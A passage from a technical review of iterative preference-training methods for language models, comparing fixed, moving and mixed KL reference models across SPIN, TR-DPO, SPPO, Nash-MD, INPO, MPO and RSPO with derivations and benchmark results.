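α · KL(π ‖ π_{t−1}) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Both KLs are averages over the same policy's answers, so they fit inside one average. Since the weights α and 1 − α sum to one, the quantity inside it is

log π − [α log π_{t−1} + (1 − α) log π₀].

The bracket is the logarithm of the two models' geometric mixture before rescaling. Dividing by its sum over all answers, C(x), turns the two penalties into a single KL from the mixture minus log C(x). Like Z(x) in the single-round derivation, C(x) has no effect on which policy is best. Two KL penalties are thus equivalent to one penalty towards a mixed reference, which is the two-model case of the geometric-mean result for several references. (Nash-MD, an algorithm that seeks an equilibrium between policies, uses the same mixture.)

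The mixture is easy to use in the DPO loss. C(x) cancels just as Z(x) does, so the code needs only each frozen model's log-probability for each answer. The derivation of DPO assumes that the answers came from the reference, but sampling from the mixture is much harder, because mixing the two models' next-token probabilities at each step does not give the mixture of their whole answers. Alami and colleagues tried to train a separate sampler for the mixture, but performance fell from the second round on. In their main runs, the rejected answers came from recent policies instead.

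α-SPIN was tested over three rounds on gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, by training only small adapter layers. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations, α-SPIN seemed to beat SPIN on humanities and science questions and was about level on mathematics, coding and information extraction. On a leaderboard of six other benchmarks, α-SPIN's average rose from 46.65 in the first round to 47.60 in the third. When the rejected answers came from only the latest policy, instead of the latest two, the third-round average was 46.69, so the source of these answers accounts for almost all of the improvement. The leaderboard results don't include plain SPIN, so they don't show the effect of the reference.

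The choice of α weakens the test further. Alami and colleagues found that with α below 0.8, the policies stayed too close to the starting model and hardly improved from round to round, so they reported results only for α = 0.95. In the simplified derivation, three rounds at α = 0.95 multiply r/β by 2.85, compared with 3 for a moving reference and 1 for a fixed one. In the earlier example, the flattering answer would reach 66%, compared with 69% with no anchor to the starting model. The anchor would matter a good deal over fifty rounds, when the multipliers would be 18.5 and 50. It has little effect over three, so the published runs are weak evidence of what a substantial pull towards the starting model would achieve.

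The failure below 0.8 is harder to explain. The derivation gives a multiplier of 2.44 at α = 0.8, so the anchor is fairly loose there too. One possible reason is that SPIN's reward is not constant. It comes from the difference between the dataset's answers and the policy's, so it shrinks as the two become more alike. Training may also have stopped well short of the best policy in each round.

### Fixed and moving references in mathematics

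*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) directly compares fixed and moving references, and treats the choice as one between two objectives. With a fixed reference, training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the search near that model. A moving reference limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total, as in the optimisation method mirror descent, so over many rounds training maximises the reward alone.

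The paper's case for the fixed reference is that a stronger pull towards the starting model reduces over-fitting and the loss of skills outside the training domain, while the moving reference should do better within that domain. The claim about forgetting relies on earlier work, and the paper's own comparison covers only mathematics, where the fixed reference should help least.

The models in this experiment solve problems by writing Python code and reading the interpreter's output, for up to six turns. Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each on a different third of 60,000 prompts. In each round, they sampled 30 attempts at each problem, paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, and trained with a version of DPO that leaves the interpreter's text out of the loss. The scores below are for Gemma-1.1-it-7B on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH set.

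| Reference | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Moving | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Moving | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Moving | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

At β = 0.1, the model trained with a moving reference scores 4.0 points higher on GSM8K and 3.2 points higher on MATH than the one trained with a fixed reference. The comparison is not quite fair, because the only fixed run also used β = 0.1. In the simplified derivation, three rounds with a moving reference at that value allow as much movement as a fixed reference at β = 0.033. A fixed run with a lighter penalty might have closed the gap.

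The run at β = 0.5 is more informative. Three rounds with a moving reference at that weight correspond to a fixed reference at about 0.17, which is a heavier total penalty than the fixed run had. The moving-reference run still scored 2.9 points higher on GSM8K and 1.7 higher on MATH. If the derivation is even roughly right here, a weaker total penalty cannot fully explain the gain. But the derivation may not hold, because the best checkpoint in a round usually came after 150 to 600 training steps, possibly well before the policy reached its optimum. Measuring each final policy's KL from the starting model would show whether it does.

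Xiong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the moving reference succeeded. Correct solutions are a small part of what a model could write, so losing variety does less harm than it would in conversation. Checking the final answer also gives a more accurate reward than a model of people's preferences does. Neither reason applies to preference training for chat, where the reward is a rough estimate and many different answers are good.

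The loss of variety hurt training even in mathematics. With β = 0.01, the first round brought the largest improvement, but the policy's attempts then became too similar to be of much use for training in the next rounds. Xiong and colleagues partly made up for this by drawing a third of the attempts from the previous round's model. With attempts from the latest model only, the MATH score was 49.5% instead of 51.2%. They also counted the problems a model solved in at least one of n attempts. Beyond 16 attempts, the trained models did about as well as the starting model, so training had mostly made existing correct solutions more likely and had not added new ones.

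Their main theorem applies to a fixed reference. Under standard assumptions, the total shortfall from the best KL-penalised policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem gives no guarantee for the moving-reference runs that produced their best scores.

### TR-DPO: updating the reference during a single run

Nothing requires developers to wait for a new round before changing the reference. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated it during a single DPO run on a fixed set of preference pairs. Their method, trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), comes in two versions. The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. The soft version blends a share α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step. (This α averages the parameters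 of two networks, so it is not the mixing share used above, which is an exponent on probabilities.)

Gorbatovski and colleagues start from the gradient of the DPO loss, which is scaled by a factor that is ½ when the policy equals the reference and falls towards zero as the gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios widens. At β = 0.05, the weight in their first experiments, a gap of 44 nats reduces the factor to 0.1. They suspect that training can get stuck when the factor is small. If the probabilities of both answers have been falling, which is common in DPO, the gradient becomes too small to reverse the fall, and the lost probability ends up on answers outside the data. Copying the policy into the reference resets the gap to zero and the factor to ½. In a toy problem, plain DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the data, while both versions of TR-DPO reduced the probability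 of those sequences.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a manual, explains the method differently. In its account, the KL penalty against a "stale" reference grows until it dominates the loss and blocks further improvement. That description fits reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty better than DPO, since DPO has no separate KL term to grow and its problem is the fading gradient.

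The soft version constrains the policy only weakly. With α = 0.6 at every step and a policy moving at a steady pace, the reference trails the policy by only about two thirds of a step. The gap therefore stays near zero and the gradient factor near ½, however far the policy has travelled, so only the learning rate and the number of steps limit the total movement.

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared TR-DPO with plain DPO on dialogue and on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in 8 of the 12 comparisons. The soft version lost on both tasks at 6.9 billion parameters, and both versions lost on summaries at 12 billion. The gains on general benchmarks were larger. With a model trained from Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% for DPO to 27.3% for the soft version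 and 27.7% for the hard one. However, the DPO figure comes from another team's paper with the same set-up, so training details may explain some of the difference. For the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 40.3% for DPO, 43.5% for the soft version and 42.8% for the hard one.

TR-DPO also provides the best evidence that a moving reference does more than weaken the penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and plotted quality, as rated by GPT-4, against the forward KL between the starting model and the trained one. At low KL, plain DPO and TR-DPO were about equal. As KL grew, plain DPO's quality began to fall, while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. Lowering β in plain DPO did not produce the same result. TR-DPO also scored higher at the same diversity of answers.

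The result is less comforting for someone who wants to keep the starting model's traits, because TR-DPO reached its best quality at a greater distance from that model. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept this, writing, "Moving away from the SFT policy is not inherently bad". Their ratings covered coherence, correctness, level of detail, helpfulness and harmlessness on 150 provocative prompts, so a trait outside that list could have changed without affecting these ratings.

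### ADPO and the problem of noisy labels

If a moving reference averages out independent errors, it should help most when labels are noisy. In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) compared a fixed and a moving reference using very small networks and synthetic data. The policy network trained on corrupted scores and then had to identify the best of four candidates. Wang trained the fixed reference briefly and then froze it for 80 passes through the data, while the moving reference copied the policy every five passes. The table gives the probability that the policy assigned to the truly best candidate, where guessing would give 0.25.

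| Kind of corruption | Fixed | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy random noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Deliberately flipped labels | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Noise with occasional extreme values | 0.709 | 0.759 |
| Different data in training and testing | 0.706 | 0.698 |

The moving reference does better in all three noisy settings, as expected from the averaging argument, and the fixed one is slightly ahead when the test data differ from the training data. However, the two columns measure somewhat different things, because Wang computes these shares from the log-ratio between the policy and its current reference, not from the policy's own probabilities. The score therefore reflects what the policy has learned since the last copy if the reference moves, and over the whole run if it is fixed.

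In a second experiment, small networks learned to imitate controllers for simulated robots. A fixed reference worked better for one robot, and a slowly moving average worked better for the other. The first result means little, because even the better student earned only about 3% of its teacher's score. Wang concludes that moving references suit exploration with noisy data and fixed ones suit learning from a stable teacher, but the evidence for this is thin and none of it comes from language models.

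### A moving average in reinforcement learning

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the fixed reference in GRPO with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. At each update, the new reference weights are η times the old reference weights plus 1 − η times the policy's weights. This needs no extra memory, since training already stores a reference model.

Their equations show how a moving-average reference changes the penalty's effect. Suppose the reward pushes the policy in a constant direction, and let k be the fraction of the gap between policy and reference that the penalty would close in one step. With a fixed reference, the policy drifts away until the penalty balances the reward, and then it stops. With a moving average, the gap also settles at a constant size, but the policy and the reference keep moving together for as long as the reward keeps pushing.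 Their speed is (1 − η)/(1 − η + k) times the speed without a penalty. At η = 0.99 and k = 0.01, for example, the policy moves half as fast as it would without one. This is the continuous version of the moving reference in the simplified derivation.

A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to answer questions with a search engine. Its average score on seven datasets was 31.2% with the fixed reference and 34.8% with the moving average. Adding a new KL estimator, which computes the KL exactly over the most likely tokens, raised the average to about 42%. The paper's headline relative gain of 35.6% combines both changes, and the reference accounts for roughly a third of it. In mathematics, the moving average raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six datasets from 50.3% to 52.8%. The model's success rate within 16 attempts also rose, which is some evidence that the moving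 average did not improve accuracy by narrowing the range of solutions.

A moving-average reference does not guarantee good results. WARP, an earlier method that combines one with a KL penalty on whole answers, scored 10.6% on the search tasks, far below plain GRPO. Zhang and Ba attribute this to the whole-answer penalty and recommend a token-by-token penalty in the loss. However, Shah and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward did better in their mathematics runs, so it is still unclear which approach is better.

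Zhang and Ba's best setting was η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps. With this setting, the averaged reference lags roughly 1,000 steps behind the policy. It would therefore stay close to the starting model in a run of a few hundred steps, and the method would differ little from using a fixed reference. After many thousands of steps, the starting model would have almost no weight left in the average.

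### Reference resets in long runs

Very long reinforcement-learning runs often use a cruder version of the same idea. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The team kept a KL penalty because it stabilised training and preserved entropy, but over the run the penalty made up a growing share of the loss and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped rising, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's state. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this technique ProRL and adds that runs with a fixed reference tend to stall after a few hundred steps.

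It is surprising that the penalty could dominate, since β was only 0.0001. At that weight, 100 nats of KL reduce the reward by only 0.01. The k3 estimator, which the run used in the loss, may explain this. In the survey's gradient formula, the penalty contributes β(u − 1) for each token, where u is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy samples a token that is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the contribution is about 1, as large as a typical reward signal. A few such tokens could produce the sudden jumps in KL that the NVIDIA team treated as a cue for a reset.

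The evidence that resets help comes from one training run. After the first stage became unstable, the team reset the reference and the optimiser, changed nothing else, and saw validation scores improve again. This is the clearest case, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reference and how much from the cleared optimiser. Two later resets came in stages where the team also doubled the number of sampled answers per prompt. The final model gained 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles over its starting point, and *Scaling Up RL* attributes these gains to several causes, including the resets.

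After the first reset, the starting model no longer appears in the objective. The new reference also lacks whatever the policy had lost by then, so the penalty now discourages the policy from recovering it.

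## Self-play objectives with a reference model

The derivations so far assume that each answer has a reward. Some self-play methods instead use the probability that one answer beats another, and treat training as a game between two policies. The game can still include the KL penalty, but the penalty now trades off against a win rate, and repeated training can converge to something other than a reward-maximising policy or fail to converge.

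### Cyclic preferences

Suppose the poet can get a frank, flattering or brief answer, and the raters form three equal groups with these rankings.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frank | Flattering | Brief |
| B | Flattering | Brief | Frank |
| C | Brief | Frank | Flattering |

Groups A and C prefer frank to flattering, groups A and B prefer flattering to brief, and groups B and C prefer brief to frank. A randomly chosen rater therefore has each of these preferences with probability 2/3, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent.

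No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these preferences. A win probability of 2/3 requires a score gap of ln 2 (about 0.69), so the frank answer would have to score 0.69 above the flattering one, the flattering one 0.69 above the brief one, and the brief one 0.69 above the frank one. If raters see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

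*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that reward maximisation can be fragile. If group A grows to 34% of raters and the others shrink to 33%, the frank answer scores highest by about 0.013 points, and a policy that maximises reward gives only that answer. A slight change in the group sizes would make it give only a different answer. The example leaves out the KL penalty. With a reference that gives each answer a third of the probability, the best policy at β = 0.1 would give the frank answer only 38% of the time. At β = 0.001, it would give the frank answer almost always.

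It is uncertain how often real preferences form cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual models impose transitivity whether or not it holds, and Munos and colleagues describe cycles within one person's preferences as a long-standing research question. The evidence from language models is indirect. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out that Bradley–Terry reward models agree with labels only about 70% of the time and that preference models do clearly better. A preference model reads both answers together and outputs the probability that the first wins, so it can represent cycles, but it might be more accurate simply because comparing two texts is easier than scoring one.

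Preference models may have another advantage for training in rounds. A Bradley–Terry score summarises how an answer does against the answers in the training data. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the scores therefore change as the policy that writes those answers changes, while the probability that raters prefer one particular answer to another stays the same. For this reason, Munos and colleagues expect that developers could keep one preference model and add to it, instead of relearning a reward model each round. They concede that with limited data a preference model will still be less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

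### The game and its equilibrium

Without a reward to maximise, the best policy can be defined as a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that an answer from policy π is preferred to an answer from policy π′. One player picks π to raise this probability and the other picks π′ to lower it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The game is symmetric, so both players can use the same equilibrium policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

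In the poet example, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the probability. Any policy that favours one answer loses to a policy that favours the answer that beats it. When group A has 34% of the raters, the equilibrium moves only to 34% frank, 32% flattering and 34% brief.

A simpler goal would be to beat one fixed opponent, such as the starting model. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that a third policy could still beat a policy that does this. Munos and colleagues saw something close to this in summarisation models judged by PaLM 2, a large language model. A model trained only against the starting model beat it 94% of the time, but won 21% of comparisons with a model trained against itself.

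In the unregularised game, the equilibrium spreads probability over several answers only if no single answer beats all the others. If one does, even with only 51% of the votes in each comparison, the equilibrium gives that answer every time. A small, consistent bias towards flattery therefore produces a policy as extreme as the one from reward maximisation without a penalty.

### The regularised game

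Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player. With the starting model π₀ as the reference, the first player maximises, and the second minimises,

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

The signs differ because the second player wants the total to be low, so both players pay for moving away from π₀. This game has exactly one equilibrium. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, state it in a form that resembles the best policy for a reward:

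π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β) / Z.

The answer's win rate against the equilibrium policy replaces the reward. Because π* appears on both sides, the formula describes the equilibrium but does not give a direct way to compute it.

The formula also limits how far the equilibrium can be from the starting model. Taking logarithms and averaging over the answers of π* gives a KL of 1/(2β) − log Z, because any policy wins half of its comparisons with itself. Win rates are never negative, so Z is at least 1 and the KL is at most 1/(2β). This bound is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 500 nats at β = 0.001.

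Suppose the starting model gives the frank answer 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. With three equal groups of raters, the equilibrium changes with β as follows.

| β | Frank | Flattering | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| Infinite | 80% | 10% | 10% |

At β = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives the flattering answer less often than either the starting model or the unregularised equilibrium, because the penalty keeps the frank answer common and the frank answer beats the flattering one. Unlike the unregularised equilibrium, the regularised one can be beaten. A policy that always gave the brief answer would win 59% of comparisons with it.

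Whether the KL penalty's effect on the equilibrium is a defect depends on how accurate the preference model is. If the preference model matches raters exactly, the penalty only moves the policy away from what they want. If the preference model makes errors, especially on answers unlike the starting model's, the equilibrium without the penalty may be a policy that raters dislike. The methods below differ in whether they treat the penalty's effect as a defect.

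### SPPO, which has no anchor to the starting model

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, aim for the unregularised equilibrium. In their method, SPPO, the policy for the next round is ideally

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

In SPPO, the step size η is the inverse of the weight on a KL penalty towards the latest policy. The reference therefore changes each round, and the reward is the win rate against the latest policy. The starting model has no role after the first round.

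In each round, the latest policy writes five answers to every prompt. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compares them, and training uses the best and the worst. For each of these two answers, the loss is

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)]².

An answer should become more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer. Unlike DPO, SPPO sets a separate target for each log-ratio.

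Wu and colleagues set η at 1,000, so an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of 300 nats. An answer whose log-probability is already above −300 cannot reach that target, since no probability can exceed 1. The small learning rate and the single pass through each round's prompts probably do much more than the loss to limit how far the model moves.

SPPO's convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, not the last one. In the three-answer example, with the same starting model and η = 10, exact SPPO updates never settle. The policy gives the brief answer 93% of the time after round 4, the flattering one 98% after round 9 and the frank one 91% after round 13. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen et al.) analyses this kind of oscillation. With suitably small steps, the average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium, but using that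 average would mean storing every policy and picking one at random for each answer.

Wu and colleagues ran SPPO for only three rounds, too few to reveal a cycle. Over the three rounds, SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5%. Their own iterative DPO runs peaked at 24.2% in round two. SPPO also raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

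Training also changed some of the starting models' other behaviour. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Mistral's score rose from 66.9 to 70.0 and Llama's from 51.7 to 58.0, with a gain in every round. The models were trained without an anchor, and a penalty that kept this behaviour fixed would have prevented the improvement.

### Nash-MD and INPO, which use a mixed reference

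Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, targets the regularised equilibrium. Each update first forms the geometric mixture

π_mix ∝ π_t^(1 − ηβ) · π₀^(ηβ),

and then moves from it according to win rates against it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The mixture serves as both the opponent and a mixed reference with a mixing share of 1 − ηβ. With suitable step sizes, the last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, so earlier policies need not be stored. After T updates, the KL between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls below 1 nat only after about 800 updates, so it is uninformative after only a few updates.

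Sampling whole answers from the mixture is impractical, so the version for language models samples from an approximation. In the summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues varied the starting model's share of the mixture used as the opponent. Against a model trained purely by self-play, models trained with shares of 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% won 59%, 50% and 55% of comparisons. With a share of 75%, the win rate was 31%. All these runs used the same KL penalty towards the starting model, so they show the effect of changing the opponent, not the reference. They did not tune the methods separately, and they present the experiment as an illustration, not as proof that one method is better.

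INPO, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the mixed reference but plays against the latest policy, which is easy to sample from. It also avoids estimating win rates. For a preferred and a rejected answer, let g be the preferred answer's log-ratio to the mixture minus the rejected one's. The loss is

(g − η/2)².

This target, averaged over noisy labels, leads to the same policy as fitting the actual win rates. It also gives the gap a definite size, unlike DPO on a single labelled pair. In theory, INPO's last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium if the log-ratios to the starting model stay bounded.

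Zhang and colleagues trained a supervised Llama-3-8B model for three rounds, labelling answers with either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a preference model. They also ran INPO with β set to zero, which removes the starting model from the loss. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Reward model | Preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
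| SPPO | – | 32.8% |
| INPO without the anchor | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

The anchor adds 2.2 points in one column and 1.0 in the other. It also helps slightly on two other benchmarks, so the effect is probably real, but it accounts for only a small part of INPO's lead over iterative DPO. Cyclic preferences don't explain most of that lead either, because INPO was still 9.3 points ahead with a Bradley–Terry reward model, which cannot produce them.

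The supervised model scored 53.4 on TruthfulQA, compared with 60.7 after iterative DPO, 63.0 after SPPO and 64.9 after INPO. Zhang and colleagues credit KL regularisation with preventing a loss of general ability in INPO and iterative DPO. However, SPPO does not penalise divergence from the starting model, and its average over six academic benchmarks was 59.5, between iterative DPO's 58.8 and INPO's 60.0.

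### Magnetic Preference Optimization, which moves the anchor

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, regard the regularised equilibrium as the wrong target because it does not reflect raters' true preferences. Their method, MPO, solves a series of regularised games so that the last policy converges to the unregularised equilibrium instead.

Within each game, every update penalises distance from both the latest policy and a fixed "magnet" policy. If the steps are small enough, the distance to that game's equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, a much faster rate than the one guaranteed for Nash-MD. A heavier magnet penalty speeds this up but moves the equilibrium further from the original game's. Once the policy is close to the equilibrium, it becomes the new magnet and the next game begins. Wang and colleagues prove that each game's exact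 solution is closer than the last to an equilibrium of the original game, and that these solutions converge to one.

In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the policy after the first game gives the frank answer a probability of 63%, the flattering answer 7% and the brief answer 30%. After five games, each probability is within 11 percentage points of one third. MPO solves each game before moving the reference, and its policy spirals in towards the equilibrium. SPPO also has a moving reference, but it takes only one step against each opponent, and its policy circles the equilibrium.

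| Method | Opponent | KL penalty towards | What provably converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Latest policy | Latest policy | The average policy, to the original equilibrium |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of latest policy and starting model | The same mixture | The last policy, to the regularised equilibrium |
| INPO | Latest policy | Mixture of latest policy and starting model | The last policy, to the regularised equilibrium |
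| MPO | Recent policy, replaced periodically | Latest policy and a periodically replaced magnet | The last policy, to the original equilibrium |

Most of these proofs treat a policy as a table of probabilities that training can set freely. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence for a related method, online IPO, when the policy has parameters, as a network does.

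Convergence to the original equilibrium is a drawback for anyone who wants to preserve the starting model's traits. If that equilibrium is unique, MPO ends at the same policy from any starting model that gives every answer some probability, so the starting model affects only the path to that policy.

In practice, MPO replaces the magnet and the opponent after a set number of updates, without checking whether the game is solved. Wang and colleagues trained a supervised Gemma-2B model on safety prompts for three rounds and scored its answers with a separate harmfulness model, where lower scores are safer. On one prompt set, the score fell from 6.4 to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 over the three rounds. A run with a fixed reference did clearly worse, which they take as support for moving the magnet. However, they did not compare against a run with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty, a comparison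 also missing from Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

### RSPO: adding an anchor to SPPO

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, test the anchor more directly. They keep SPPO's loss and add one term:

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)]² + λ · R(π, π₀).

R measures distance from the starting model and λ is its weight. With λ = 0, RSPO is SPPO. R can be reverse KL, forward KL, a combination of the two, or the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

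For reverse KL, the code averages [log(π/π₀)]², which is twice the k2 estimator. The loss is then a sum of two squares. Leaving out the rescaling of probabilities, its minimum for each answer is at

log π = [log π_t + λ log π₀ + η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)] / (1 + λ).

This is a mixed reference with a mixing share of 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.67 at λ = 0.5, which anchors the policy much more strongly than the 0.95 used in α-SPIN. It also shortens each step. If win rates stayed constant and each round reached its optimum, three rounds would move the policy by three full steps under SPPO and by 1.4 steps under RSPO.

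Tang and colleagues prove that RSPO's last policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game under two main conditions. The step size must not exceed the penalty weight, and R must curve at least as strongly as negative entropy. Forward KL on its own does not meet the second condition. The description of RSPO as SPPO with one added term suggests that the experiments kept SPPO's default step size of 1,000. If so, the step size far exceeded the penalty weight, and the theorem does little to explain why RSPO worked.

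#### Results by round

The experiments start from Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, with PairRM as the judge during training. As in the SPPO experiments, about 60,000 prompts are split into three parts, one per round. To measure diversity, Tang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and used the first 200 tokens to compute Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between each answer and the others. A lower Self-BLEU means more varied answers. For Mistral, the table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by Self-BLEU.

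| Round | SPPO | Reverse KL | Forward and reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% / 0.751 | 25.5% / 0.747 | 23.2% / 0.747 | 26.7% / 0.745 |
| 2 | 26.9% / 0.754 | 32.3% / 0.730 | 27.9% / 0.743 | 28.8% / 0.740 |
| 3 | 28.5% / 0.758 | 34.2% / 0.691 | 35.4% / 0.714 | 30.0% / 0.739 |

In round one, the latest policy is still the starting model, so the extra reverse KL mostly makes the update smaller, and the scores are close. The scores diverge in rounds two and three, when the latest policy differs from the starting model. The best runs with the other starting models also scored slightly below SPPO at first and above it by the end. Llama reached 43.7% against SPPO's 38.8%, and Gemma reached 51.8% against 50.5%.

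SPPO's answers became slightly more alike over the three rounds, while those of the reverse-KL run became more varied. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL has a reputation for doing the opposite. They suggest that a starting model with several common kinds of answer can pass that variety on, but they do not report the starting model's Self-BLEU. If it was near 0.75, training with the penalty increased the variety rather than preserving it. If it was near 0.69, the first round reduced the variety and the later rounds restored it. The data show only that the anchored policies ended up more varied than SPPO's.

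#### SPPO's decline in later rounds

Tang and colleagues also reran SPPO on Mistral for nine rounds.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled score peaked in round three, while the raw score, which tends to favour long answers, kept rising until round six. The six additional rounds suggest that SPPO eventually over-optimises against PairRM, although Wu and colleagues had concluded from their three rounds that it did not. Prompts had to be reused after round three, which may also have contributed to the decline in the length-controlled score.

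A plot in *RSPO* shows reverse KL reducing this decline, but all the RSPO scores in its tables come from the first three rounds, when SPPO was still at its peak. Most of the published advantage therefore cannot come from preventing a later collapse. PairRM also rated the best Mistral RSPO model's answers above SPPO's in 57% of comparisons. If the penalty worked only by stopping the policy from exploiting PairRM, that score should have been lower. The penalty seems to have made the optimisation more effective as well.

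A better judge may provide some of the same benefit. With Llama, SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the judge did about as well as RSPO with PairRM.

#### Forward KL, reverse KL and length

With Mistral, a heavier reverse-KL weight produced longer answers, and reverse KL gave the largest gains in raw win rate. Tang and colleagues attribute these gains to reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour, which lets the policy concentrate on the better kinds of answer. A heavier forward-KL weight shortened answers and lowered the win rate. They attribute the shorter answers to forward KL's mode-covering behaviour and the lower win rate to its failure to meet the curvature condition.

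In the main version of the forward penalty, the gradient pushes up the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to π₀(y)/π(y), which the code caps at 10. The push is 5 for an answer that the starting model gave five times as often as the policy, and 0.2 for one that the policy gives five times as often as the starting model. The penalty therefore mainly restores answers that have become rare, and does little to restrain those that training has made common. Mistral's answers averaged 1,676 characters before training and 2,163 after three rounds of SPPO, so the restored answers would tend to be short. They would also tend to be answers that PairRM had marked down. Reverse KL pushes probabilities up or down in proportion to the log-ratio, so it can restrain the answers that training has favoured most.

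That does not explain why reverse KL made answers longer, and Tang and colleagues do not explain it either. The problem is clear in the Llama results because Wu and colleagues measured the length of the starting model's answers.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average length in characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,899 | 22.9% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 2,066 | 38.8% |
| RSPO, forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 1,948 | 36.6% |
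| RSPO, reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 2,504 | 43.7% |

Length is a simple trait with a known starting value. Forward KL kept it close to that value, with some loss of quality. Reverse KL raised quality but moved length more than three times as far from the starting value as SPPO did without regularisation. A penalty on the whole distribution can evidently fail to limit the change in one trait, or even increase it.

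#### Tuning the weights

Tang and colleagues tuned the type and weight of the penalty for each starting model but ran SPPO with its default settings. The best penalty was forward and reverse KL together for Mistral, reverse KL at λ = 0.5 for Llama, and reverse KL at λ = 0.1 for Gemma. They designed the Mistral combination to raise the length-controlled win rate, which is also their main result.

Reducing the forward-KL weight in the Mistral run from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the final score from 35.4% to 32.2%, which removed almost half of the lead over SPPO. Rerunning SPPO changed its round-one score by 1.6 points, more than the 1.3-point gain with Gemma. The gains with Mistral and Llama are large enough that an anchor probably helped. But SPPO with a smaller step size would also have moved less per round, and without that run it is hard to say how much of the gain came from anchoring to the starting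 model.

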